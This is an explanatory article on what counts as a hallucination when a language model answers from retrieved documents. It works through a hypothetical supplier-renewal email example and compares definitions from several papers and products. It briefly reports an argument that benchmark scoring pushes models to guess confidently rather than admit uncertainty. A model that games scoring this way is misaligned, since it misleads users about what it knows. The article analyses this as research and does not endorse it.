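# What counts as a hallucination when a language model answers from retrieved documents

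## How an assistant answers a question from retrieved records

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Training on a very large body of writing gives it this ability, along with a good deal of information about the world. That information does not normally include the contents of a particular company's mailbox, so developers of workplace assistants connect the model to a search system. When someone asks a question, the assistant searches for relevant emails, files or other records, and the model writes an answer with those records in its input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

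Retrieval lets an assistant answer questions about private or recent matters, but the model can still add statements that no record contains. People often call such statements hallucinations, even though they can be true. They also use the word for false statements, which is a different fault because a false statement can be copied exactly from a record that is wrong.

### One request from start to finish

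In a hypothetical example, a company buys a service from a supplier called Northwind, and the contract is up for renewal. An employee asks the company's assistant what Northwind agreed about the renewal.

The assistant's program first turns the question into a search. A simple search matches words. Many systems also match by meaning, as Lewis, Perez and colleagues did in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that gave RAG its name. One neural network converts every passage in the collection into a list of numbers, a vector, and a second network does the same for the question. The search then scores each passage *z* against the question *x* by the inner product of the two vectors, d(*z*) and q(*x*):

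p(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp( d(*z*) · q(*x*) )

The system passes the highest-scoring passages to the model. Lewis and colleagues searched 21 million hundred-word passages from Wikipedia in this way. A workplace assistant searches the firm's own material instead. In its transparency note for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft describes a search over emails, chats, documents and meetings, limited to what the person asking already has permission to open.

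For the Northwind question, the search returns two emails, which are the retrieved text. In the first, from Tuesday 3 March 2026, Dana Ortiz of Northwind offers 12 months for $48,000 if the customer signs the contract by Friday. In the second, from 5 March, a colleague writes that Legal still has to check clause 7. The search does not return the contract, which is elsewhere in the company's files.

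Next the program builds the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, by combining the emails and the question, usually with some instructions. Lewis and colleagues joined the question and the passages end to end, and also trained their model for the task. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, left the model unchanged, put the documents in front of its input, and still got large improvements in how well it predicted text. Because this method needs no extra training, a developer can use it with a model that runs on another company's servers.

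The language model then receives the question and the retrieved text and returns an answer or a summary. This step is the extraction function. Some products check the output before anyone sees it. Copilot, for example, makes further calls to the firm's data at this point and runs security and compliance checks.

Not every request goes through all of these steps. In one setup that Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues tested in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), the model first outputs either a search request or a direct answer. An ordinary model requested a search for only 41% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. It answered the rest without retrieved text.

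In the Northwind case, the search did run, and the answer contains seven claims. A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own.

| | Claim in the answer | What the two emails contain | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northwind offers 12 months for $48,000 | Dana's offer, in nearly those words | Yes |
| 2 | That is $4,000 a month | The total and the term, from which the figure follows | Yes |
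| 3 | The deadline is 6 March | "Friday", in an email dated Tuesday 3 March | Yes |
| 4 | Legal has approved the contract | The opposite: Legal still has to check clause 7 | No |
| 5 | Northwind is based in Leeds | Nothing | Yes, and publicly known |
| 6 | Payment is due in 30 days | Nothing; the term is only in the contract that the search missed | Yes |
| 7 | Dana asked for a call on Monday | Nothing, and neither does any other record | No |

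All seven can appear in the same fluent paragraph, and nothing in the wording need mark off the last four from the first three.

### Where the extra statements come from

It is natural to picture the model finding facts in the emails and copying them out. What it does is closer to continuing a text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program picks one. In the notation of Lewis and colleagues, the probability of token *y*ᵢ is

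p_θ( *y*ᵢ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁ )

where *x* is the question, *z* is a retrieved passage and the remaining terms are the text written so far. The subscript θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. Lewis and colleagues call these the parametric memory. Model memory is a plainer name for what a model learned in training and can state without a document. Every word of an answer depends on the question, the records, the preceding words and this memory together. With Dana's email in the prompt, "$48,000" becomes far more probable than it would otherwise be, but no part of the formula forbids a word that has no basis in *z*.

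Lewis and colleagues found that their model drew on both the retrieved passages and its own memory to write a single book title. The model was writing a quiz question about Ernest Hemingway from several passages. At the word "Sun", it gave the most weight to the passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of the title, the weight spread out over the passages, which suggests that none of them mattered much any more. When the researchers gave the words "The Sun" to a similar model with no passages, it completed the title from memory.

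Lewis and colleagues also found that their system answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly in cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that can only copy text from the documents would have scored zero on these. Some of the answers may have followed from clues in the passages, but the model's memory is the obvious source for many of the others. They listed this as an advantage, and it is one for someone who wants a correct answer to a general-knowledge question, but it is a problem for someone who needs to know what is in the emails.

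Cohen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that memory contributes to unsupported answers. They trained pairs of small models on the same text, but for one model in each pair they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. That model learned how sentences work but had few names to attach facts to, so it had almost no ability to answer factual questions from memory. Both models then answered questions with a search tool, under an instruction to use only the retrieved evidence or decline. With the placeholder-trained models, unsupported answers fell from 21.5% to 13.2% on Natural Questions and from 18.7% to 11.4% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Part of that fall may be because these models also searched more often, and so had evidence in front of them more often. Memory cannot be the whole cause, since models with hardly any stored facts about named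 things still produced unsupported statements.

A model can give answers that the retrieved records don't support partly because it is trained to produce likely text, which is not always supported text. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues made this point about summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). Developers train most summarising systems to make human-written summaries probable, word by word, and this does not necessarily reward staying with the document. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that grading also encourages guessing, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A model that always guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty, so developers who optimise for those scores end up with models that guess. They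 intend the analysis to cover models that search and retrieve as well.

A model can still answer wrongly when its prompt contains the right information. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there too, because so much of their training text associates short distances with walking. On 500 such everyday questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. The models had no retrieved documents, so these error rates do not apply to answers drawn from email, though the same mechanism might. Legal approval is a familiar part of a contract renewal, and a model can write that it has happened even with the email about clause 7 in its prompt.

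The clearest case is a question for which the search finds nothing useful. *MemGuard* (2026), a paper on assistants that store personal details about their users, describes two patterns of error in this case. One assistant retrieves nothing relevant and answers from general knowledge with the title of a well-known book, *Atomic Habits*. Another retrieves nothing and answers that the user has two siblings, a detail that has no source.

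Claims 5 and 7 in the Northwind answer match these two patterns. Claim 6 is odder because it gives the correct payment term, which the model had no way to learn. The model wasn't trained on the company's private contract, and the search missed it. But 30 days is a very common term, so it was a likely continuation that happened to match the contract. The call on Monday was equally plausible, but it didn't match anything.

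Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested how often models invent answers when the documents contain none. Roig filled a database with made-up facts, generated documents from it, and asked 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) questions, including some about people and organisations that appear in none of the documents and details that particular documents leave out. Every model invented some answers. The lowest rate was 1.19%, with about 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that Roig could test at that length had rates above 10%. Some models were good at finding facts in the documents but poor at avoiding invented answers. Newer models may well do better.

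Some products are also meant to go beyond the records. Microsoft's support page *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* warns that Copilot "may give a more general answer" when it finds no relevant sources. Whether such an answer is a hallucination depends on the definition of the word, which has changed more than once.

### How the word changed its meaning

Machine translation researchers were early users of the term "hallucination". Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, gave several systems the German sentence for "Look around you". A neural system trained only on translations of the Koran returned "Take heed of your own souls." An older kind of system, trained on different text, left some of the German words untranslated, which at least alerts the reader to a problem. The neural output was good English but unrelated to the input,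 and Koehn and Knowles worried that such "hallucinated content" would mislead people. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material".

At this stage, "hallucination" meant a spectacular failure, but it soon came to include small ones. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) includes a translation that adds "happily" and "with his friend", neither of which is in the original sentence. By then, Maynez and colleagues had applied the word to summaries, counting any stretch of text that the source document does not support. Their annotators compared BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the machine-written ones. Under this definition, a true statement can be a hallucination. One of the articles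 is about the London mayoral election but never gives the year. A model's summary correctly added "2016", as did the journalist's own summary. Maynez and colleagues still classed it as a hallucination, though they thought such additions acceptable when they improve the summary.

Then chatbots began answering questions without a source document, and "hallucination" no longer implied a comparison with a source. Kalai and colleagues use the word for "plausible falsehoods", such as the three different wrong birthdays a chatbot gave for one of the paper's authors. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent content that is factually inaccurate *or* unsupported by external evidence, which covers both the new meaning and the old one.

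Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether researchers check it against the retrieved passage or against real-world facts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it conflicts with the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

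### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness, often called groundedness in product documentation, means that an answer agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong. Factuality means that the answer is true, whether or not it has a source.

In the Northwind answer, the first three claims are faithful to the two emails and factual. The claims about legal approval and the Monday call are neither faithful nor factual. The claims about the Leeds office and the 30-day payment term are factual but not faithful to the emails.

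Faithfulness is also easier to check than factuality. Anyone with the answer and the two emails can judge faithfulness in a minute or so. Judging factuality means finding out where Northwind has its office, what the contract contains and whether Dana ever mentioned a call. An employee who has only the emails cannot tell whether the payment term or the Monday call is true, because the emails mention neither.

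An answer can also be faithful to the retrieved text but false. Suppose Dana meant to offer $84,000 but typed $48,000 in the email. The answer "$48,000" would report the email accurately but get the price wrong, and comparing it with the retrieved text would not reveal the error. Old records cause the same problem. Microsoft cautions that Copilot can give outdated answers when a user points it at an earlier version of a file.

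## Competing definitions and what each one counts

Researchers and companies have used faithfulness and factuality to define hallucination in several precise ways. Depending on the definition, one to four of the seven claims in the Northwind answer count as hallucinations.

### Text that the document does not support

Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source document doesn't support, so their definition depends only on faithfulness to the document. It allows paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document.

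In the Northwind answer, the allowance for inference covers the monthly cost and the deadline because both follow from Dana's email. The claims about legal approval, the Leeds office, the payment term and the Monday call have no support, so all four are hallucinations under this definition, even though two are true.

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations by where their content comes from. An *intrinsic* hallucination combines material from the document in a way that the document does not support. For example, one system summarised an article on the London mayoral election by calling Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not confirm that he had held it. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that the document lacks, such as the first name "Nigel", which another system gave to the candidate Zac Goldsmith. Either kind can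 be true. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting the two, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has produced a true intrinsic hallucination.

Later authors kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their meanings. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. The two definitions often agree, but they classify a claim such as "Dana sent clause 7 to Legal" differently. Everything in that sentence comes from the two emails, so it is intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition. The emails neither support nor contradict the claim as a whole, so it is extrinsic under the survey's.

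*HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, judges extrinsic hallucinations against the model's training data instead of a document in the prompt. The Leeds claim could pass that test because Northwind's address is public and may well have been in the training data. A low rate of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used. "Contradicted" and "unsourced" are clearer labels for the survey's two categories.

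### Support and truth together

Support and truth are separate properties of a claim, so the seven claims need a table with two dimensions.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Price and term (1), monthly cost (2), deadline (3) | None here |
| **Contradicted** | None here | Legal approval (4) |
| **Unsourced** | Leeds office (5), payment term (6) | Monday call (7) |

The two empty cells can be filled only if the record is wrong. If Dana mistyped $84,000 as $48,000, the answer "$48,000" is supported but false, and "$84,000" is contradicted but true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar example: the model receives a text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it conflicts with the text.

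Most definitions of hallucination cover some of these six cells. Maynez and colleagues include all of the bottom two rows. A definition based on falsehood alone, like the "plausible falsehoods" of Kalai and colleagues, covers the right-hand column, including a price copied faithfully from Dana's mistyped email.

### One formula for several definitions

Liu and colleagues try to fit the existing definitions into a single one. They define hallucination as an inaccurate picture of the world that shows in the model's output, and they require whoever is judging the output to specify which world they mean. Their method has four steps:

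1. **Choose a reference world**, *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*). *S* is the set of possible states of affairs, *H* is the set of possible interaction histories (instructions, earlier conversation, logs), and *R* is a set of rules about which combinations are allowed. In the Northwind case, Legal has finished its check in some states and not in others. A rule that the emails are accurate and current excludes the states in which Legal has finished.
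2. **Specify the view**, *V*(*W*, *x*), which is the part of that world relevant to the input *x*. In their examples, this is mostly what the model can see. Here it is the two emails.
3. **Set a conflict policy**, *P*, for cases where sources disagree. One possible policy is that retrieved emails override model memory.
4. **Split the answer** *y* **into claims**, *C*(*y*), and give each claim *c* a value with a truth function:

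*T*(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

The truth function depends on the chosen *W* and *P*. The definition is then:

*y* hallucinates ⇔ *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one *c* in *C*(*y*)

One false claim makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. Splitting the answer into claims takes some care, because "Payment is probably due in 30 days" is a different claim from "Payment is due in 30 days". Liu and colleagues exclude the hedged version from their framework unless the model states something testable, such as a 70% probability.

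The formula gives three different results for the Northwind answer, depending on the reference world. If the reference world is what the two emails establish, and anything they leave out is unknown, only the claim about legal approval is false. If the emails count as a complete account, the claims about the Leeds office, the payment term and the Monday call are also false, for a total of four. If the reference world is the real world, the claims about legal approval and the Monday call are false.

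Liu and colleagues would accept all three as legitimate uses of the framework. They want people who report a hallucination rate to state their reference world and conflict policy, so that others can interpret the number. That is reasonable, but the developer of an email assistant still has to choose among the three.

### What silence in the source means

With the two emails as the source, whether the answer contains one hallucination or four depends entirely on how the judge treats what the emails don't mention. Under what database researchers have long called the *closed-world assumption*, anything that the records neither state nor imply is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, it is unknown. The closed-world assumption is justified for a complete staff list, because anyone missing from the list doesn't work there, but a folder of emails usually justifies only the open-world assumption.

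In *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a claim is true if the stated facts and rules yield it. Otherwise, it is false if the records explicitly deny it. The assumption about silence applies only when neither condition is met. The paper also includes a mixed option, the *local* closed-world assumption, under which silence means "false" for the kinds of fact that someone has declared complete and "unknown" for everything else.

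In one of their examples, a rule permits software to be deployed if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that the software passed its unit tests but contains nothing about approval. Under the open-world assumption, whether the software may be deployed is unknown, so an assistant should ask for more information. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is no, so the assistant should refuse.

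Models don't always apply the assumption they are given. Belardinelli and colleagues tested six models on 320 scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in the stated assumption. In 192 of the scenarios, changing the assumption could change the correct answer. The share of these that a model got right in all three versions ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 94% of all the individual questions correctly but got all three versions right in only 77% of the 192 scenarios. It mostly erred by answering "unknown" when the prompt had declared the relevant facts complete. Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and these results suggest that stating the assumption in a judge's prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply it.

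A judge can also err in the other direction, by counting unsupported claims as false. *LLMpedia* (2026) generates encyclopedia articles from a model's memory and checks them. Its checking prompt allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". According to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses the two verdicts and inflates the rate of false claims.

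Liu and colleagues use both assumptions in their examples. In one, a model summarises an article about a company called TechCorp, and the article is defined as complete and authoritative. In another, a model answers a question about the fictional country of Freedonia from a retrieved document. The model invents a capital, which the document contradicts, and a population of two million, which the document doesn't mention. Liu and colleagues mark the capital false and the population unknown. If the model had invented only the population, the answer would not have counted as a hallucination.

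This is a problem for Liu and colleagues' claim to have absorbed the earlier definitions. Their formula reproduces Maynez and colleagues' verdict on the correct year "2016" only if the judge treats the article as complete, which would make a true date "false". Similarly, it gives the count of four for Northwind only if the judge treats the two emails as a complete account and therefore marks Northwind's actual location, Leeds, as false.

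The way out is to separate two decisions: whether a claim is false, and whether the answer may include it. *When Verification Fails* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, applies the closed-world idea to the second. For a claim *c* and a body of evidence *E*:

accept *c* ⇔ for every part *c*ᵢ of *c*, some evidence in *E* entails *c*ᵢ

The open-world version rejects a claim only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it. For example, the closed-world rule rejects the sentence "Northwind offers 12 months for $48,000, payable in 30 days" because the emails don't support the payment term, while the open-world rule accepts it. Rejecting the sentence doesn't imply that the payment term is wrong, so a developer can treat the emails as an incomplete record and still require them to support every claim in the answer.

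### Different counts for the same answer

Some definitions don't count an unsupported claim as a hallucination if it is true. *RAG Hallucination*, an evaluation LatticeFlow offers to developers, counts a claim only if it is neither supported by the retrieved references nor correct according to a target answer. The claims about legal approval and the Monday call meet both conditions, so the evaluation counts two of the seven claims. An unsupported claim that is partly correct gets half a point.

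The method comes from Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, who divide an answer's claims into shares. *Faithfulness* is the share that the retrieved text supports. *Self-knowledge* is the share that is correct but has no support there, and *hallucination* is the share that is incorrect and has no support there. Every claim falls into exactly one group, so the shares add up to one. For Northwind:

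3/7 + 2/7 + 2/7 = 1

Ru and colleagues judge whether a claim is correct by checking it against a reference answer prepared in advance, not against the world. A reference answer about the renewal might well include the payment term, but it probably wouldn't mention Leeds. If it doesn't, the Leeds claim counts as a hallucination despite being true, and the score rises to 3/7. The count of two assumes that the reference answer covers everything true in the response.

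| Rule | Northwind claims that count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No support in the retrieved text (Maynez and colleagues) | Legal approval, Leeds office, payment term, Monday call | 4 of 7 |
| Neither supported nor correct (LatticeFlow) | Legal approval, Monday call | 2 of 7 |
| Contradicted by the retrieved text (Liu and colleagues, with silence as "unknown") | Legal approval | 1 of 7 |

So a developer could cut the reported rate from 57% to 14% without changing a word of the answer.

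Two other definitions are based on citations and apply to the whole answer, so they don't fit in the table. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes an assistant for Bloomberg employees, counts an answer as hallucinated if it cites any web address that was not among the retrieved documents. The answer passes when *c*′ ⊆ *c*, where *c*′ is the set of cited addresses and *c* is the set of retrieved ones.

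The Northwind answer passes because it has no citations, and therefore none to documents that weren't retrieved. It would also pass if every sentence cited Dana's email, including the sentence about the Monday call. Kabra and colleagues count a real citation that doesn't support its claim as a separate error, which they call citation drift. Their definition catches invented links, which had appeared in their pilot, and a program can apply it by comparing the list of cited documents with the list of retrieved ones. Someone who reads only "0% hallucination" could easily think it means that the documents support every claim.

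*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition to evaluate AI tools for legal research. A response is hallucinated if it is "either incorrect or misgrounded". An *incorrect* response contains a factual error, and a *misgrounded* one misinterprets the source it cites for a key statement or cites a source that doesn't apply. The paper's example is a response stating that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The response is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, but hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. If it cites nothing, it is *ungrounded*, which the paper classes as incomplete rather than hallucinated because the response makes no false assertion about a source.

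Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists usually do. If a search returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it accurately, a computer scientist would normally call the answer grounded. Magesh and colleagues call it misgrounded because they judge the search and the writing together, and a lawyer needs the law that applies.

The Northwind answer is a hallucination under this definition because its claims about legal approval and the Monday call are false. Without those two claims, the other five are all true, and the answer would be incomplete because it cites nothing. If the model then cited Dana's email for the payment term, the answer would be a hallucination again, even though the term is correct.

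Vendors of these legal tools used narrower definitions. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its Lexis+ AI product. When Magesh and colleagues asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool offered a real case with a real citation, but someone else had written the opinion. The link was still hallucination-free in LexisNexis's sense. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those rates are now mainly of historical interest because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out.

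### Which definition fits an extraction function

For an extraction function that answers from emails, the best default is Maynez and colleagues' rule that a claim with no support in the source is a hallucination, whether or not it is true. The main reason is that the employee asked what Northwind agreed, and the assistant searched the mail to answer. A reader will therefore take "payment is due in 30 days" as a report of something in those records, as if the sentence cited the emails. If the emails don't support it, the payment term is close to what Magesh and colleagues call misgrounded, even without a visible link.

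Magesh and colleagues measured legal tools against the facts of the world, but they write in a footnote to the 2024 preprint of their study that comparing the output with the tool's input would be more important for contract analysis or document summarisation.

The rule is also practical for live questions, because support is easier to check than truth. LatticeFlow's metric needs a target answer, which is available in a test set but not when an employee asks a new question. Judging truth in general requires an outside authority on the facts, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls an external oracle.

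People who search documents for a living often seem to want the same thing. Rogue Scholar's *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (2025), a post about academic search, describes a user whose search tool had picked out a paper because of false statements in its abstract. The user wasn't unhappy with the tool, because the mistake was in the paper and anyone could check it. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the email case, where an employee can trace a wrong price to Dana's message and ask about it, but can't trace an invented call on Monday to any source.

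The best argument against the rule is that it gives the same weight to very different faults. A sentence about Leeds does no harm, while a false statement that Legal has approved the contract could lead someone to sign it. LatticeFlow defends its own metric on these grounds, arguing that a correct claim from model memory can still be useful and that operators need to distinguish a model that adds such claims from one that fabricates. LatticeFlow's metric is probably more informative for comparing general-purpose assistants on a test set with good reference answers.

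Counting only contradictions makes sense when the developer wants the model to add background knowledge, since a claim shouldn't then be rejected just because the documents don't mention it. It doesn't suit the Northwind question, because it would allow the invented Monday call, which no email contradicts. EvidenT's check is worth running on any assistant that prints links, because it takes little effort and an invented link is never acceptable, but it can't replace checking the claims themselves.

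Recording why each claim failed is a simple way to address the objection about weight. For the Northwind answer, a log listing one contradicted claim and three unsourced ones keeps the false legal approval separate from the rest. Someone who later looks up the facts can mark the Leeds office and the payment term as correct but unsourced, and calculate LatticeFlow's figure from the same log. They couldn't do this if the log contained only "four hallucinations".

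## Correct statements that are not in the retrieved text

Two of the four unsupported claims in the Northwind answer are true. The supplier does have its office in Leeds, and payment is due in 30 days. Researchers disagree about whether to call such claims hallucinations. Under the *strict rule*, any claim the source doesn't support is a hallucination, even if it is true. Under the *tolerant rule*, an unsupported claim is acceptable if it is true, though some versions require that it also be common knowledge.

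In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. They class the date as an extrinsic hallucination because it isn't in the reference text, though they note that it may be accurate. A more lenient evaluator would check whether the date is correct before calling it a hallucination.

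### The strict rule

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the strict rule to 17,790 responses. They gave 2,965 inputs to six models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. The inputs were 989 everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, 1,033 records of restaurants and nightlife venues to turn into descriptions, and 943 news articles to summarise. Two annotators read every response, marked each span of text that conflicted with the input or had no basis in it, and sorted the spans into four types.

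| Type | In the source | In the response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of about 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people |
| Subtle conflict | A trademark law covers "disparaging" marks | The law covers "disqualified" marks |
| Evident baseless information | A restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe says to stir in onions | The recipe says to stir in cooked onions |

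The two conflict types cover claims that contradict the retrieved text, and the two baseless types cover claims that are not in it. The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained any hallucination, and 78.8% of the time on which spans were hallucinated.

Niu and colleagues labelled unsourced text as a hallucination even when it might be true, such as a local officer's name that is not in the source or a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also tagged these spans *implicit_true* so that anyone who doesn't count true but unsourced statements as hallucinations can filter them out.

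There are two reasons to count a correct statement as a hallucination when the retrieved text doesn't support it. Language models fairly often get detailed facts wrong, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date. Developers of RAG applications therefore usually tell the model not to state facts that the retrieved text doesn't support, and a model that states them anyway has broken that instruction.

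The point about errors weakens as models improve, but the point about dates doesn't, because no model can have learned in training that a supplier moved office last month. The point about instructions holds only if the developer gave them. Niu and colleagues told the models to keep to the source for the questions and the venue descriptions, but for the news articles they just asked for a summary of a certain length. A model that added a true detail to a news summary broke no instruction, but the annotators still marked the detail as a hallucination.

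The tag makes it possible to see how much depends on the choice of rule:

| Task | Hallucinated spans | Tagged as possibly true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 2,927 | 846 | 28.9% |
| Describing venues | 9,290 | 907 | 9.8% |
| Summarising news | 2,072 | 175 | 8.4% |
| All | 14,289 | 1,928 | 13.5% |

Removing every tagged span still leaves 12,361 hallucinations, so the dispute affects a fairly small part of the total for these models. It affects a larger part in question answering, the closest of the three tasks to an email assistant. The tag means only that a span may be true, and Niu and colleagues don't describe annotators looking up the facts.

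Removing the tagged spans hardly changes the ranking of the six models by number of hallucinated spans. The order stays the same for questions and for news, but the smallest and largest Llama 2 models swap places for venue descriptions.

### The tolerant rule

Professional writers also add facts that aren't in the text they summarise. The 500 BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used came with one-sentence summaries by journalists. Under the strict definition, 76.9% of these summaries contained a hallucination, about the same as for the four models in the study. This is partly because each summary was the introduction to its article, so it could easily contain a fact that the rest of the article didn't repeat. Even so, a rule that counts three-quarters of professional journalists' summaries as hallucinated doesn't measure how good a summary is.

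Maynez and colleagues defend such additions on the grounds that summarising naturally draws on what the writer knows. A lively sports report, for instance, depends on the reporter's understanding of the game. They acknowledge that researchers have no consensus on whether to tolerate true hallucinations, and they themselves accept an addition only if it is true and improves the summary. The sentence about Leeds is true, but it doesn't help an employee who asked about a renewal.

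In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) argue that true additions often help people understand a summary. In their main example, an article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the model's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contains neither the title nor the first name, but a reader who doesn't follow European politics needs at least the title.

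They also applied the tolerant rule in training, penalising a summarising model for names, places, dates and numbers that a classifier judged false, but not for true ones missing from the article. At one setting of the penalty, the share of these items that the classifier judged true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%. Because the same classifier determined the penalty, part of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy it. Two independent tools for checking summaries against the article showed smaller improvements.

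Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to RAG in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They explicitly reject the RAGTruth definition. They think only factual errors should count as hallucinations, and that catching false claims matters more than catching unfaithful ones. They point out that retrieved passages can be wrong, incomplete or irrelevant. A detector that checks only for support would miss an error like Dana's mistyped price.

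Their method estimates the probability that a claim *c* is true by treating supported and unsupported claims separately, where *r* is the retrieved text:

P(*c* is true) = P(*c* is faithful to *r*) · P(*c* is true | faithful) + P(*c* is unfaithful to *r*) · P(*c* is true | unfaithful)

A strict detector needs only the probability that a claim is faithful to the retrieved text. The score used by Fadeeva and colleagues also includes the probability that the claim is true if it is unsupported, so an unsupported claim can still score high. To estimate this second probability for long answers, they remove the retrieved text from the model's input and calculate how probable the claim's words are without it. They reason that an unsupported claim must come from the model's own knowledge, so the model's confidence without the documents is a sign of whether the claim is true.

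In *HALLUCINOT*, Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower tolerance for business use. They work at AIMon Labs, the company behind a hallucination detector called HDM-2, and they divide a model's output into four classes. *Context knowledge* is information in the documents the model received. *Common knowledge* consists of widely accepted facts that someone could confirm in a source such as Wikipedia, and they say a detector shouldn't penalise these when they are correct. *Enterprise knowledge* is information private to an organisation that the documents don't include, such as an internal policy or a product catalogue. *Innocuous statements* are pleasantries like "I'd be happy to help with your question".

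Even a strict rule needs the last class, because some sentences make no claim about Northwind or anything else that an employee might rely on. No email supports "I'd be happy to help", for example, so a detector that applied the strict rule to every sentence would report a hallucination in most polite answers.

HDM-2 first scores each token of an answer for whether it contradicts the documents or lacks support in them, then combines the scores for each sentence. If a sentence scores above a threshold, a second step checks whether it is correct common knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, the documents list the members of Metallica, with Lars Ulrich as the drummer, but don't give the band's country. The detector accepts the statement that Metallica comes from the USA as common knowledge, and marks "Lars Ulrich is a guitarist" as a hallucination. If the answer instead says the band comes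 from Canada, the detector marks that as a hallucination too.

### How often the additions are true

Tolerating additions is easier to justify if most of them are true, but the two main studies appear to disagree on whether they are. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Cao and colleagues found 441 true hallucinated items and 421 false ones, so about half were true. Both studies used BBC articles from the same collection, so subject matter doesn't explain the difference, most of which probably comes from what each study counted.

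Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole, so one false detail made the whole summary false. For each of the 1,869 machine-written summaries that contained a hallucination, three annotators looked for evidence in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google. The summary counted as true only if all three agreed that it was. For example, one summary correctly added "2016" to the London mayoral election but counted as false because it also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

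Cao and colleagues judged each named entity (a person, place, date or number) separately. They extracted 2,838 entities from 800 summaries and found that the article supported 1,921 of them. Another 55 misused something in the article, and they left these out of their experiments. The rest were hallucinations, 441 of them true and 421 false. They counted an entity as false if they found nothing online to settle the question. By their method, the "2016" in the mayoral summary would be a true hallucination and "Zac Goldwin" a false one.

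The choice of unit can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose that each addition has a 51% chance of being true, as in Cao and colleagues' data, and that a summary contains three of them. If they are independent, all three are true with probability

0.51³ ≈ 0.13

so 87% of such summaries would be false as a whole, even though half the additions were right. Real additions aren't independent, and many summaries have fewer than three, so this shows only how the two results could both be correct.

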